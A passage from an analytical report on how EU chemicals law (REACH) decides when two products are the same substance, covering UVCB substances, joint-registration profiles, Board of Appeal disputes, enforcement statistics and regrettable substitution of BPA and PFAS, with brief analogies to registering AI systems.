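ECHA treats enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, more leniently. It identifies them mainly by the reaction they speed up, and an international union of biochemists assigns each reaction a number. Two enzyme concentrates with the same number can be the same substance even if different microbes produced them, as long as their hazards do not differ significantly and warrant the same classification. This is the closest that REACH comes to registering a capability. It works because biochemists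 had already agreed on a list of reactions and because the hazard condition separates concentrates that do the same job but are not equally safe.

### One number, several substances

Companies often looked for partners by reference number, which proved unreliable for UVCB substances. The numbers came mainly from the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS), a list of about 100,000 substances on the market between 1971 and 1981. Officials compiled it from several sources, including the American inventory, without trying to make each entry correspond to exactly one substance. Nicolas found entries for "triesters" of one oil with sorbitol, "monoesters" of another and just "esters" of peanut oil. He asked whether a product consisting entirely of peanut-oil triesters belonged under the peanut-oil entry, which was not clear from the inventory.

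Seubert gave a worse example, in which three manufacturers could all use the same number for a family of pyridinium salts, although laboratory analysis found short carbon chains in one product, long ones in another and a broad range in the third. He concluded that the products needed different registrations. He also described two arnica extracts, one made with ethanol and the other with high-pressure carbon dioxide. Both fitted the same inventory entry, but he thought companies would have to look closely at the hazard data before registering them together.

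ECHA's *Identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2017), a short guide for managers, says that companies whose substances have the same identification number must join the same registration, but must also check that their substances are in fact the same.

### The 2014 proposal

By 2014 ECHA had clear examples of UVCB substances that could not share an entry, but no general test for which ones could. It proposed one that July in *2014 SID Workshop* (2014), a background paper for an October meeting in Helsinki. The paper addressed the question "who can register together?"

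Companies would describe their products by chemical structure as far as possible, then add the reaction if structure was not enough, and the process if that was still not enough. This order came from the old EINECS reporting rules, which had asked companies to be as precise as possible. ECHA wanted a test that built on existing practice and was equally strict for UVCB substances and others.

Nicolas, who worked at the agency, demonstrated the method on a product made by reacting coconut fatty acids with trimethylolpropane. Trimethylolpropane is an alcohol with three places where a fatty acid can attach, and a molecule with all three filled is a triester. Coconut fatty acids vary in length and any of them can attach at any of the three places, so the product contains many different triesters and can't be named after just one.

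1. **Structure.** The reaction runs to completion, so the product consists of triesters. The 80 per cent rule applies here to the whole group of molecules, not to any one of them.
2. **Reaction.** Triesters could come from many acids and alcohols, so the description adds "reaction products of coco fatty acids with trimethylolpropane".
3. **Process.** The description is already sufficient, so the company adds nothing.

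Another company's product is the same substance if it matches on both structure and reaction. The company has a different substance if it stops the reaction early and gets mostly diesters, with only two places filled, or if it reacts the coconut acids with another alcohol. But running the reactor at 120°C instead of 100°C would not normally matter. Starting from a more reactive form of the same acids would not normally matter either, because ECHA recognised that different reactions can lead to the same esters.

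The comparison could have three outcomes:

- **Presumed the same.** The descriptions match and rest on structure, so the companies can register together with one basic set of hazard data.
- **Plausibly the same, if justified.** The descriptions match, but they rest only on the process, or one of the products departs from the 80 per cent rule. The companies can register together if they show that the hazard data cover all their products.
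- **Not the same.** The descriptions differ, so the companies must register separately.

The middle category is the most useful part of the proposal. A process is weak evidence of what a product contains, and under this scheme companies that relied on weaker evidence had to explain more but did not automatically lose the right to share an entry. A test with only two answers would have forced every doubtful case into "same" or "different", and so would have wrongly lumped or split more products.

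### Administrative and hazard sameness

The 2014 paper also distinguished two meanings of "the same". Two products have what ECHA calls administrative sameness if companies may register them together. They have hazard sameness to the extent that hazard data on one also describe the other. ECHA held that neither implies the other.

Two products can share an entry but differ in their hazards, because up to a fifth of a product's contents doesn't count under the 80 per cent rule. The two grades of 2-chlorotoluene are one substance, but if the less pure grade contains a toxic impurity, it may need a different warning label. ECHA described the main constituents as a common baseline for sharing data, to which registrants must add any differences caused by impurities.

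Different substances can also have the same hazards. Nicolas cited a dispute over products from two manufacturing processes, only one of which included a step to extract dust. One product had a high ash content and the other a very low one. In his view they were two substances and could not share a registration even if their hazards were identical. He thought a criterion based on hazards alone would be too unpredictable. Such a criterion would also be impractical, because companies need to know who their partners are before they can agree which tests to commission.

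In *Rights and obligations resulting from SID considerations*, Jacquet (2014), a lawyer at the agency, described the identity rules as creating a presumption that one set of data fits the products of everyone in the entry. A company that departs from the rules loses the presumption, but may still use the shared data if it can show that they apply to its product. If it can't, it must submit its own data, though it may argue from results on similar substances. Jacquet stressed that the purpose of registration was to identify hazards, not to get identity right for its own sake.

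Chemical law does not fully separate a substance's identity from its hazards. ECHA uses hazards to decide whether enzyme concentrates are the same substance and whether Fragrance AH can have one entry. In practice, regulators decide easy cases by composition and often use hazards to decide borderline ones. That seems reasonable, but it means that companies with unusual products cannot always establish a product's identity before they know its hazards.

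### Recital 45 and the industry's reply

The text of REACH ties the identity of UVCB substances to their hazards. Recital 45, part of the explanatory preamble, allows companies to register a UVCB substance as a single substance despite its variable composition, as long as its hazards stay much the same and lead to the same classification.

ECHA and the chemical industry read the recital differently. Nicolas took it to mean that variation within a UVCB substance is no reason to divide it. He did not think it allowed companies to combine different UVCB substances on the grounds that their hazards are alike. Annys (2014), in *Industry reflections on substance identity*, spoke for Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, and wanted the basic principle to be "one dataset – one registration". He saw no legal basis for applying the 80 per cent rule to UVCB substances, since the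 recital mentions no percentages. He also pointed out that the recital requires UVCB substances in one entry to have the same hazard classification, while other substances can share an entry even if their classifications differ.

Annys was right about that inconsistency, which undermines ECHA's aim of treating all types of substance alike. But his principle would make identity depend on whether companies can agree that one set of data is enough, and they have an interest in agreeing. ECHA's order of description at least gives an official something to check before looking at the hazard data.

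The two sides agreed about the middle category, "plausible, if justifiable", which Annys welcomed as an admission that difficult cases need expert judgement. He summed up the problem as "how different is different to become a different substance?"

ECHA's *Workshop on Substance Identification and 'Sameness'* (2014), the meeting's agenda, assigned four groups to try the method on real petroleum products, solvents, metals and dyes. It is unclear what they concluded. ECHA does not seem to have adopted the proposal as a formal test, since neither the chapter on sameness nor the appendix on joint registration in its 2023 guidance includes the three outcomes.

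Some of the reasoning survives in that appendix. It starts from the rule that a significant change of source or process creates a different substance, but allows companies to register together if they can show their products are similar enough and the hazard data fit all of them. That is very close to "plausibly the same, if justified". But companies did not get a clear statement of when they can presume two UVCB substances are the same.

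### The substance identity profile

ECHA added the appendix in December 2016 to explain the substance identity profile, a document in which joint registrants set the limits of their entry. According to Annys, ReachCentrum, an industry organisation that managed groups of registrants, developed the profile because Cefic's general advice was not practical enough for daily work.

A profile gives the substance's name and reference numbers, the range of concentrations for each relevant constituent, and any stabilisers. For a UVCB substance, it can also describe the source and process. In ECHA's example, three companies make a substance called A, with different impurities. The figures are percentages by weight.

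| Constituent | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Agreed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80–100 | 80–100 | 80–100 | 80–100 |
| B | 0–15 | none | 0–5 | 0–15 |
| C | 0–5 | none | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| D | 0–10 | none | none | 0–10 |
| E | none | 0–5 | none | 0–5 |
| F | none | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| G | none | 0–15 | none | 0–15 |

The profile takes the widest range for each constituent. The lead registrant reports these limits with the hazard data, and every company, including the lead, reports what it makes, so an official can compare each company's product with the limits of the entry.

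When a fourth company arrives, it checks whether its product falls within the profile. If not, the companies discuss whether the existing hazard data would still apply. They can widen the profile, or the newcomer can register separately. Companies can also split an entry if they find while gathering data that it is too broad. ECHA warns against setting limits so narrow that they exclude competitors, and warns that combining every company's ranges for a UVCB substance may produce a profile too broad to describe one substance.

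Limits set separately for each constituent can admit combinations that nobody has tested, a problem the guidance doesn't discuss. In the example, a newcomer's product that is 80 per cent A, 10 per cent C and 10 per cent G would fit the profile, although none of the three companies makes anything containing both C and G. The hazard data are supposed to cover the full extent of the profile, but companies are most likely to have tested what they sell.

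Writing a shared profile can also force rivals to reveal their recipes to each other. To avoid this, companies can give the details to an independent trustee, who compares them in confidence. ECHA's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2016), a consultation draft of the appendix, would also have let a company leave a secret impurity out of the shared profile. The company would have had to disclose the impurity in its own file and show, for each hazard the impurity might affect, either that the shared data still applied or that it had done its own test. The 2023 text omits this passage, but companies can still opt out of shared data to protect confidential information.

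Through the profile, registrants negotiate the identity criterion within official rules. They know their products far better than ECHA does, and they can adjust the entry as new companies join. They also have reasons to make it broad, since every additional member shares the cost of the data. The main check on its breadth is that they must be able to defend the data for every product they include.

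### The American inventory

The United States uses a simpler test of identity. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of existing substances. If a chemical is already on the inventory, a company can generally start making it without filing its own registration. Otherwise, the company must notify the EPA and wait for a review. An inventory entry therefore covers a chemical regardless of who makes it, whereas REACH requires each company to register.

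The inventory has two classes. Class 1 is for substances with a definite structure that a chemist can draw. Class 2 is for substances without one, including UVCB substances, which the EPA names largely by their starting materials and manufacturing process. The European rules draw partly on this approach. ECHA cites EPA papers on complex reaction products and UVCB substances, and a 1978 EPA list of terms for oil refinery products.

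For Class 1 substances, the American rule avoids most arguments about percentages, because 2-chlorotoluene, for example, is the same molecule at any purity. But the entry contains less information about what a particular company sells. Two products with the same molecule and very different impurities share an American entry, and no one has to agree on a profile or show that one set of hazard data fits both. Molecular identity also doesn't account for particle size, which later caused disputes over nanomaterials.

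## What did the chemical identity rules cost, and could they be enforced?

The last deadline for registering existing chemicals under REACH was 31 May 2018. By then, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*, 13,620 companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances, about four per substance. *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, a summary of a June 2026 report by the consultancy CIRS Group, counts another 18,911 initial registrations between 2021 and 2025. The total is therefore probably above 100,000, less any that companies have withdrawn.

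Only about 361 of the roughly 3,800 registrations a year in that period were for new substances. About nine in ten newcomers seem to make or import something already on the register, so they have to find out whether their product belongs in an existing entry. Companies also filed 45,189 updates in those five years, more than two for every initial registration.

### The work of agreeing on sameness

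No published figure seems to exist for what companies spent on identifying their substances, as distinct from fees and hazard tests, but the work itself is better documented. An article in the Chemical Industry Journal, a trade magazine, describes the usual laboratory methods. Companies use ultraviolet and infrared spectroscopy for basic identity, nuclear magnetic resonance or mass spectrometry for the precise structure, and chromatography for purity. An importer that buys the same substance from several foreign suppliers may need a set of results for each. The article advises companies to start early, because they often learn from the analysis that a product is not what they had assumed.

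Companies cannot easily share this cost the way they share the cost of hazard data. The lead registrant usually circulates only reference numbers and maximum impurity levels, and every other company must analyse its own product and is liable for the result. Ten companies in one entry may split the cost of one set of animal tests while each pays for its own spectra.

UVCB substances, the ones with unknown or variable composition, take more work because the manufacturing process is part of their identity. Consultants from the firm Exponent, also writing in the Chemical Industry Journal, say companies need to know details such as reaction times, temperatures, pressures and the proportions of the ingredients. Rivals may refuse to disclose these. Importers may not know them, since many have only a safety data sheet, a technical data sheet and perhaps a reference number from the manufacturer. They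 then have to persuade the manufacturer to reveal its process, probably under a confidentiality agreement. The consultants thought small firms might need to hire outside help. Consultants sell that help, so they have an interest in saying this, but the list of tasks makes it believable.

The number of small firms the rules deterred is harder to establish. When the register held 54,019 registrations, before the 2018 deadline, ECHA counted 2,465 from small companies and 1,006 from micro companies, together about 6 per cent. This low share is weak evidence that the identity rules kept small firms out, because the deadlines started with the largest tonnages and many small firms did not yet have to register. Others never would, because they made less than a tonne or bought their chemicals within the EU. Still, the agency evidently thinks small firms need more help. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025*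 (2026) records the launch of an action plan for small and medium-sized firms, a section of the website for them and a first focus group, 18 years after REACH took effect.

### Why one count found 22 per cent and another 15

The burden depends heavily on how many substances are hard to identify. The study behind the European Commission's *Substance Identity in REACH* (2016) put "complex" substances at over 22 per cent of the register in January 2014. In October 2014, Nicolas put UVCB substances at 15 per cent and called the other 85 per cent well-defined.

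Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Commission's contractors were looking for every substance likely to be hard to identify, and their 13 groups included organic-inorganic salts and a residual group called "others". If UVCBs made up 15 of the 22 percentage points, they would be about two thirds of the complex substances, which fits the contractors' description of those substances as mostly UVCBs. The rest would be substances that ECHA counts as well-defined but that can't be identified by composition alone.

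The contractors also sorted substances using public information, while ECHA could see the full files. A substance's type also depends partly on what its registrants declare. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) in case A-010-2015 records that in March 2015 the French company Rhodia changed its description of a sodium aluminium silicate from a substance with one main constituent to a UVCB. The material had not changed, but in a count based on declared types it would have moved from the 85 per cent group to the 15 per cent group.

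The contractors then examined 2,202 registration files for 223 complex substances, up to 20 for each, to study how companies identified their substances. They did not assess whether the files complied with the law. The files were more consistent where an industry association or consortium had organised the work. The contractors concluded that no widely applicable test of sameness was possible for complex substances, and recommended that each sector develop its own. They also found that the identity profile worked well, but that its template, designed for well-defined substances, needed changes for UVCBs.

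### Petroleum substances

This advice is most developed for oil refining. A refinery separates crude oil into streams by boiling point and then processes many of them further. A stream can contain a very large number of hydrocarbons, in proportions that vary with the crude oil and the plant's settings.

Nicolas used the output of a steam cracker, a unit that breaks hydrocarbons apart with heat and steam, to illustrate the choice of how broad an entry should be. He showed several possible descriptions:

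- "Steam cracker distillate", which gives only the process;
- "Hydrocarbons, C4", which gives only the size of the molecules (four carbon atoms);
- "Hydrocarbons, C4, steam-cracker distillate", which gives both;
- "Hydrocarbons, C4, steam-cracker distillate from hydrotreated light naphtha", which adds the feedstock;
- "Reaction mass of butane and but-1-ene and (Z)-but-2-ene", which names the molecules and leaves out the process.

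If a plant switched to another feedstock, its stream would still fit the third description but not the fourth. It would also fit the fifth, as long as the same three molecules remained the main constituents. None of these descriptions is chemically wrong, so chemistry alone cannot determine how many entries the stream needs.

The EU's old chemical inventory had mixed these approaches. It often defined petroleum substances by their predominant family of molecules, such as aromatics, and their range of carbon numbers, as well as by process. Nicolas saw this as a possible way to compare refinery streams by structure first, as ECHA was proposing for other UVCBs.

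The refiners have concentrated on making their measurements comparable. In March 2026 their research body, Concawe, published *Guidance to Registrants on Methods for the Identification of Petroleum UVCB Substances*, after a revision of the REACH annex that lists the identity information companies must supply. The guidance specifies what to enter in the composition and analysis sections of the registration file and which industry-standard test methods to use. The petroleum industry developed and validated these methods, so results from different companies and laboratories can be compared. Customers also accept the results as evidence of product quality, so refiners probably run many of these tests anyway. That would make identification cheaper for them than for, say, an importer of plant extracts.

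Standard methods ensure that refiners who disagree are working from the same numbers, but they do not settle how different two streams must be to need separate entries. Even with these methods, an industry with large companies and its own technical body was still issuing new instructions on identification 19 years after REACH took effect.

### What the compliance checks found

ECHA checks every registration for completeness and examines a selection more fully for compliance. After the first two registration deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, it called correct identification "a frequent shortcoming in registration dossiers", as quoted in the Chemical Industry Journal. The Exponent consultants report that the usual faults were too little detail about composition and too little analytical evidence.

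Between 2009 and 2025 the agency reviewed 16,100 registration files covering 2,380 substances, according to ChemRadar (2026), a regulatory news service. More than 10,000 of the reviews took place in the last five years of that period, according to CIRS Group's summary. They led to 1,198 decisions, in which the agency demanded 6,693 further items of information, or between five and six per decision.

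*ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (Product Safety Letter, 2026) reports that ECHA carried out 214 checks on about 1,200 registrations that year and sent 208 requests for more data. The agency aims its checks at serious hazards in high-tonnage substances rather than sampling at random, so these figures do not show that nearly every registration is defective. They also do not give a rate of identity defects, because they count missing toxicity studies and inadequate descriptions of composition together.

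If a file falls short, ECHA can require the company to supply what is missing by a deadline. It received 241 replies in 2025, some of them to earlier requests, and judged 70 per cent sufficient. It urged national authorities, which impose the penalties under REACH, to act on the rest. Companies can also challenge ECHA's decisions before its Board of Appeal, an independent decision-maker within the agency. The board's rulings show most clearly what happens when a company and the agency disagree about what a substance is.

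### The power-station powder

Some coal-fired power stations remove sulphur from their exhaust gas by semi-dry absorption, which leaves a powder. The powder contains almost no ash if the plant filters the ash out beforehand; otherwise the two come out together. UTEX, a Polish company, registered the powder and described both versions in one file. Nicolas later cited this dispute as an example of two substances that could not share an entry.

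ECHA opened a compliance check in January 2012. That July it ordered UTEX to delete everything that did not concern the ash-free powder, and said the ashy version was a different substance that needed its own registration. It reasoned that extracting the dust significantly changed the process and the composition.

UTEX was willing to delete the material only if it did not have to register the ashy version separately. It argued that the ashy version was a mixture of two substances, both already registered, because powder and ash do not react with each other and their particles merely lie side by side. It also submitted studies that it said showed the two versions had similar toxicity. ECHA answered that the ashy version was not a mixture, because nobody had deliberately blended the powder and the ash.

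The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2014), in case A-008-2012, mostly supports the agency's view of identity. The Board held that powder and ash produced together in one process are a single UVCB substance. The company could not physically separate them and did not try to control their proportions. But if a plant collects the ash and the ash-free powder separately and somebody then blends them, the blend is a mixture and needs no registration of its own. Two piles of powder with the same composition could therefore have different legal statuses, like the difluorobenzene isomers in ECHA's guidance.

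The Board also confirmed that different substances cannot share one file, "regardless of whether they have the same hazard properties", so it saw no need to examine UTEX's toxicity studies.

UTEX nevertheless won. ECHA had decided, with good reason, that the file was about the ash-free powder. The name on the file, the first composition listed and the sample used in the hazard tests all indicated this. But the Board ruled that only the registrant may choose which substance to register, however persuasive the agency's assumptions. ECHA should have told UTEX that the file seemed to cover more than one substance and asked it to remove anything unrelated to the one it meant to register. The Board annulled the decision, returned the case to ECHA and refunded the appeal fee.

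The ruling also states that ECHA can't order a company to register a particular substance and can't check whether a company has registered everything it should. National inspectors are responsible for both, and they will usually know less about substance identity than ECHA does.

More than two years after the check began, the Board still could not tell which substances UTEX had to register. At the hearing, ECHA learned that other companies might be recovering the powder from power-station waste, which could change the description of the process and so the identity of the substance. UTEX does not seem to have been avoiding its duties, since it had consulted its national helpdesk, ECHA's helpdesk, outside experts and ECHA staff at public events. The rule left a diligent company, ECHA and the Board all uncertain, so it is not clear enough for a product of this kind.

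### Cement dust, silica and lubricating oil

A similar question had already come up over dust from cement kilns, which the Italian company Italcementi registered as one UVCB substance. ECHA objected that the composition varied widely and that dust collected at significantly different points and temperatures should have separate registrations. The company replied that it used only one manufacturing process, that all the dust had the same hazards, and that it all ended up in a single silo.

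ECHA then softened its wording, saying only that the fractions were "likely" to be different substances, and extended the deadline for supplying information. But it announced the extension three days before the new deadline. *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2013), in case A-007-2012, annuls ECHA's decision because of this short notice and does not rule on whether the dust is one substance. The reasoning in the UTEX case does not obviously settle that question either, because the silo could hold the output of one process or a blend of several. ECHA has since given companies at least three months to respond to such decisions.

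The dispute over Rhodia's silicate was about the terms ECHA used. ECHA had asked for identity information on each "grade", "form" and "nanoform" of the substance, since particle size can affect hazards. Some of the companies feared that "grade" meant every commercial product they sold, and ECHA had to reassure them by telephone that it did not. Its Board of Appeal noted that neither REACH nor the agency's guidance defined "grade" or "form" as ECHA used them. The Board annulled the Rhodia decision and three others on the same substance, as National Law Review's *European Chemicals Agency Board of Appeal Annuls Four Decisions Requesting Substance Identity* (2016) reports.

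ECHA sometimes wins appeals. ECHA's *Board of Appeal's decision examines the substance identity requirements for a UVCB* (2014) describes a product in which a compound called a phenate and a lubricating oil formed a colloid, a fine dispersion of one material in another. One issue was whether the oil counted as a stabiliser. The Board rejected the company's appeal and left ECHA's demand for more information in place.

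ECHA lost against UTEX because it overstepped its powers and against Italcementi because of a deadline, so these cases do not suggest that the Board thought poorly of its chemistry. But each annulment delayed ECHA by at least a year, and a company can keep its registration while the dispute continues.

### 111 separate registrations of charcoal

Even a clear identity criterion needs somebody to apply it. ECHA (2013) noted that its count of individual registrations included cases in which several companies had registered the same substance separately, possibly in breach of the duty to register jointly. Charcoal became the test case for these separate registrations.

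The German company REACheck Solutions led the joint registration of charcoal and owned the hazard studies. In July 2013 it wrote to a Bulgarian company, Nikimol, offering access to the animal studies. Nikimol does not seem to have replied, and six days later it submitted its own registration. ECHA accepted this as complete after three days and issued a registration number, although everyone agreed that the substance was charcoal and ECHA had told Nikimol that it must join the existing registration.

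According to the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) in case A-022-2013, the completeness check was fully automated and verified only that the required fields contained text, not that the text meant anything. The agency conceded that Nikimol's file contained text which "clearly does not satisfy the information requirements". Charcoal had 9 separate registrations when REACheck first complained in March 2013. The number rose to 34 while the parties exchanged written arguments and to 111 by the hearing in October 2015.

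The Board annulled ECHA's decision to accept the registration as complete. ECHA then had to check the file again and give Nikimol a deadline to supply whatever was missing, so the annulment did not automatically reject the registration. The Board held that ECHA must make sure the required information is there, although it need not judge its quality at that stage, and that it must reject registrations made outside an existing joint one. The Board also pointed out that when a company files separately, the companies that comply split the cost of the data among fewer members, and their joint file may rest on less evidence.

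This did not fully close the loophole. The law firm Steptoe, in *ECHA's Board of Appeal Issues Significant Decision on REACH Joint Submission Obligations*, read the ruling as allowing companies to opt out of some of the shared data but not all of it. Two years later, the Board ruled more permissively in another dispute over charcoal. ECHA's *Summary of Decision of 23 March 2018 of the Board of Appeal* (2018) explains that a company may submit all of its own data as long as it does so within the joint registration, and that neither ECHA nor the lead registrant can keep the company out. The Board called this a narrow exception that ECHA should scrutinise carefully. ECHA's 2026 report, as summarised by CIRS Group, still lists opt-outs among the problems with registration.

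### Entries that outsiders cannot identify

An inventory can also fail because the public cannot tell what its entries refer to. *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution* (Wang, Walker and colleagues, 2020) combined 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions and found more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, up to three times earlier estimates. Companies had claimed the identities of over 50,000 as confidential, and up to 70,000 more had ambiguous descriptions.

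Up to a third of the combined list was therefore of little use to anyone trying to match an entry with a product or a pollutant. Confidentiality and ambiguity need different remedies. The law could require a regulator to disclose what a confidential entry contains, which the regulator may know exactly, but an ambiguous description may leave the regulator as uncertain as everyone else. Ambiguous descriptions also make the total of 350,000 less certain, because nobody can reliably remove duplicates without knowing which substances the entries describe.

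### Which problems did the identity rules cause?

Some of these problems would remain even if everybody agreed on what the substance was. There was no disagreement behind the charcoal registrations, but companies had a financial reason to avoid sharing the cost of the data, and the software made this possible. Most of the missing toxicity studies would still be missing, because REACH requires more tests at higher tonnages whatever the substance is called. Companies would also still owe fees, although splitting a product into two entries can mean paying twice.

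By contrast, UTEX's and Italcementi's disputes came directly from the identity rules, as did the laboratory work and the negotiations over UVCB profiles. The silicate case is harder to classify because the companies and ECHA mostly disagreed about how finely to describe a substance within its entry. That mattered because the hazards of very small particles may differ.

Registering substances instead of products has also made it harder for importers of mixtures to comply. National inspectors checked imports in 2024 and found breaches of the registration rules for 7 per cent of substances imported on their own, but for 32 per cent of those imported in mixtures, according to Chemycal, a regulatory news service. An importer of paint has to find out what is in it and add up the yearly tonnage of each substance. The tonnage threshold adds to the confusion, but it also applies to substances imported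 on their own, so it cannot easily explain why the breach rate is more than four times as high for mixtures. Some importers may be evading the rules. Many others probably think of what they bought as a single product and do not realise that the law treats it as several substances.

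## Did makers change or relabel products to escape chemical lists?

A chemical maker gains if its product counts as different from a substance whose listing brings a restriction, or as the same as one that an old entry exempts from review. The EU's AI Act already creates both incentives. Its exemption for older systems rewards providers for keeping a tool the same, while a provider whose system officials have ordered off the market would want the next version to count as a new system.

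Suppliers of illegal drugs clearly changed their products to avoid control lists. Makers of plastics and non-stick coatings also replaced restricted chemicals with similar ones, but regulators had pressed them to find replacements, so this is harder to call evasion. Companies that benefited from old list entries mostly did not need to change or relabel anything.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA), which can mimic the hormone oestrogen, is used in hard plastics, food-can linings and the coating on till receipts. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and from almost all till receipts in 2020, and manufacturers began to advertise products as "BPA-free". Many had switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF), which the rules on BPA did not cover. When ECHA surveyed makers of receipt paper in 2020, it found that BPS was replacing BPA.

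*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of BPS and BPF, two replacements for BPA. On average, BPF was about as strong an oestrogen mimic as BPA, although results varied widely, and BPS was about a third as strong. Only seven of the studies used live animals, and the rest were laboratory tests, which can show that a chemical acts on hormones but not what dose would harm a person. The EU has since classified BPS as toxic to reproduction, so the concern about it is no longer based only on laboratory tests.

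Lehmler and colleagues (2018) analysed urine samples from a 2013–2014 US national health survey and found BPA in 96 per cent, BPS in 89 per cent and BPF in 67 per cent. The median BPA level in adults was still more than three times the median BPS level. Ye and colleagues (2015) studied smaller sets of samples from US adults going back to 2000 and found that BPA levels began to fall after 2010 while BPS levels rose. One would expect this pattern if manufacturers were replacing BPA with BPS.

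None of this shows that manufacturers meant to dodge the rules. A chemical that works in the same factory and the same printer is likely to resemble the one it replaces, and a company looking in good faith for a cheap alternative to BPA would have tried BPS early. But the rules named only BPA. Toxicologists had studied BPA for decades and knew much less about BPS, and under a list of named substances, that lack of knowledge made BPS less likely to be restricted.

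### PFOA

PFOA is one of the PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), synthetic chemicals nicknamed "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers used it to make non-stick coatings. In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight American and foreign companies to cut their PFOA emissions by 95 per cent by 2010 and to work towards ending them by 2015. DuPont replaced PFOA with another PFAS, which it sold under the name GenX.

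The phase-out did reduce exposure to PFOA. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70 per cent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018.

It has been hard to establish whether GenX is safer than PFOA, the chemical it replaced. In 2021 the EPA judged that people could safely take in 3 nanograms of GenX a day per kilogram of body weight. Its figure for PFOA, from 2016, was then 20 nanograms, so the replacement looked worse than the original. In 2024 the agency cut the PFOA figure to 0.03 nanograms, which made PFOA look a hundred times worse than GenX. The ranking reversed because scientists had learned more about PFOA, and a regulator choosing between the two chemicals in 2021 could easily have chosen wrongly.

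The best-known exposure to GenX is in North Carolina. Mei Sun, Detlef Knappe and colleagues (2016) found an average of 631 nanograms per litre in river water entering a drinking-water plant downstream of the factory. Chemours, the DuPont spin-off that now owns the site, said in 2017 that much of the chemical came from a different production line from the one making the PFOA replacement. That line had been releasing it as a by-product since about 1980, decades before GenX went on sale. The EPA had ordered DuPont in 2009 to capture 99 per cent of its GenX emissions, but the order did not cover the same molecule when it was released as a by-product.

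Kotlarz and colleagues (2020) tested the blood of 344 local people after the factory had curbed its discharges. They found no GenX, which seems to leave the body fairly quickly, but they found other fluorinated chemicals from the factory in most of the samples.

DuPont openly notified the EPA of the replacement, GenX, as a new chemical, and the agency reviewed it and attached conditions. A register of new substances is supposed to lead to this kind of review, yet DuPont was still able to replace one chemical with another from the same troublesome family.

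### Listing the whole family

ECHA calls this common pattern "regrettable substitution". AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, uses the phrase when explaining the EU's proposal to restrict nearly all PFAS at once.

The argument for restricting the whole PFAS family is mostly about speed. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), an audit published in November, found that restricting a PFAS in the EU takes five years on average and that manufacturers often then replace it with another PFAS already on the market. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. Even in batches of 20, at five years a batch, restricting those 1,400 would take 350 years. The auditors also found that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS. They concluded that REACH's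 principle of "no data, no market" had largely remained theory for this family.

The proposal avoids the queue by using a structural feature to define PFAS. It covers any substance with that feature, including ones not yet invented. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, puts the number of chemicals covered at around 14,000, well above the auditors' figure for the family. The discrepancy matters less than it would for a list of names, because an inspector needs to recognise members of the class and doesn't need to know how many there are.

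No general EU restriction on PFAS is in force yet. Five countries proposed one in 2023. ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026 and, CMS reports, considered the existing rules insufficient. The agency's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November, which, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, ended almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The European Commission must now draft the law. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that it is planned for early 2027, while the law firm White & Case, in *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, says only that adoption is expected during 2027.

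The evaluation has therefore taken only slightly longer than the average restriction of one PFAS, a good result for a proposal that covers thousands. But the auditors found that nobody has started another PFAS restriction at EU level since the proposal, so one side effect of the evaluation is that manufacturers have gone several years without a new one being proposed. Some member states gave up waiting and passed stricter rules of their own.

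Industry's main objection is that the class is too broad. It includes gases, liquids and solid plastics, and manufacturers of the plastics argue that these are too stable, and their molecules too large, to enter the body. Supporters of the broad class reply that persistence is reason enough, because all these substances either last for a very long time or break down into others that do. Both claims can be true, so the disagreement is over whether persistence alone justifies a restriction, which chemical evidence can't settle.

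Some uses also currently have no good substitute. The draft opinion on costs and benefits supported exemptions for particular uses, and the risk committee wanted exempt companies to manage their emissions, label their products and report to ECHA. Environmental groups accept some exemptions but want them to be rare. The European Environmental Bureau's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026) calls for "few and strictly time-limited derogations".

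The evidence on those uses is uneven. ECHA (2026) told stakeholders in June that its committees had not evaluated eight sectors in detail, including military equipment, sealing materials, printing and technical textiles. Those sectors came up late, through comments on the original proposal. Exempting them would also bring back some of the boundary disputes that regulating chemicals as a class is meant to avoid. For example, if technical textiles are exempt and clothing is not, someone has to decide which category a firefighter's jacket belongs to.

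A broad class can be easier to enforce than a list of names. A laboratory cannot test a raincoat for thousands of substances, but it can measure the total amount of fluorine in it. The 2023 proposal uses this measurement as a screen, and if the total is above a set level, the supplier has to show where the fluorine comes from. An AI register that listed classes of capability would need a test about as cheap as this one. Someone still has to run the test, and a third of EU member states told the European Court of Auditors that they had made no targeted checks for PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

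The EU has banned only some bisphenols from food packaging. Its ban on BPA, which began to apply in January 2025, also covers other bisphenols that the EU has officially classified as hazardous in certain ways. In 2022, ECHA and national authorities reviewed 148 bisphenols and concluded that just over 30 needed restricting. A ban on all 148 would have included more than 100 others, some harmless and many unstudied. The narrower rule allows these, but a manufacturer can still switch to an unstudied bisphenol and use it until the EU classifies it as hazardous.

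### Fentanyl

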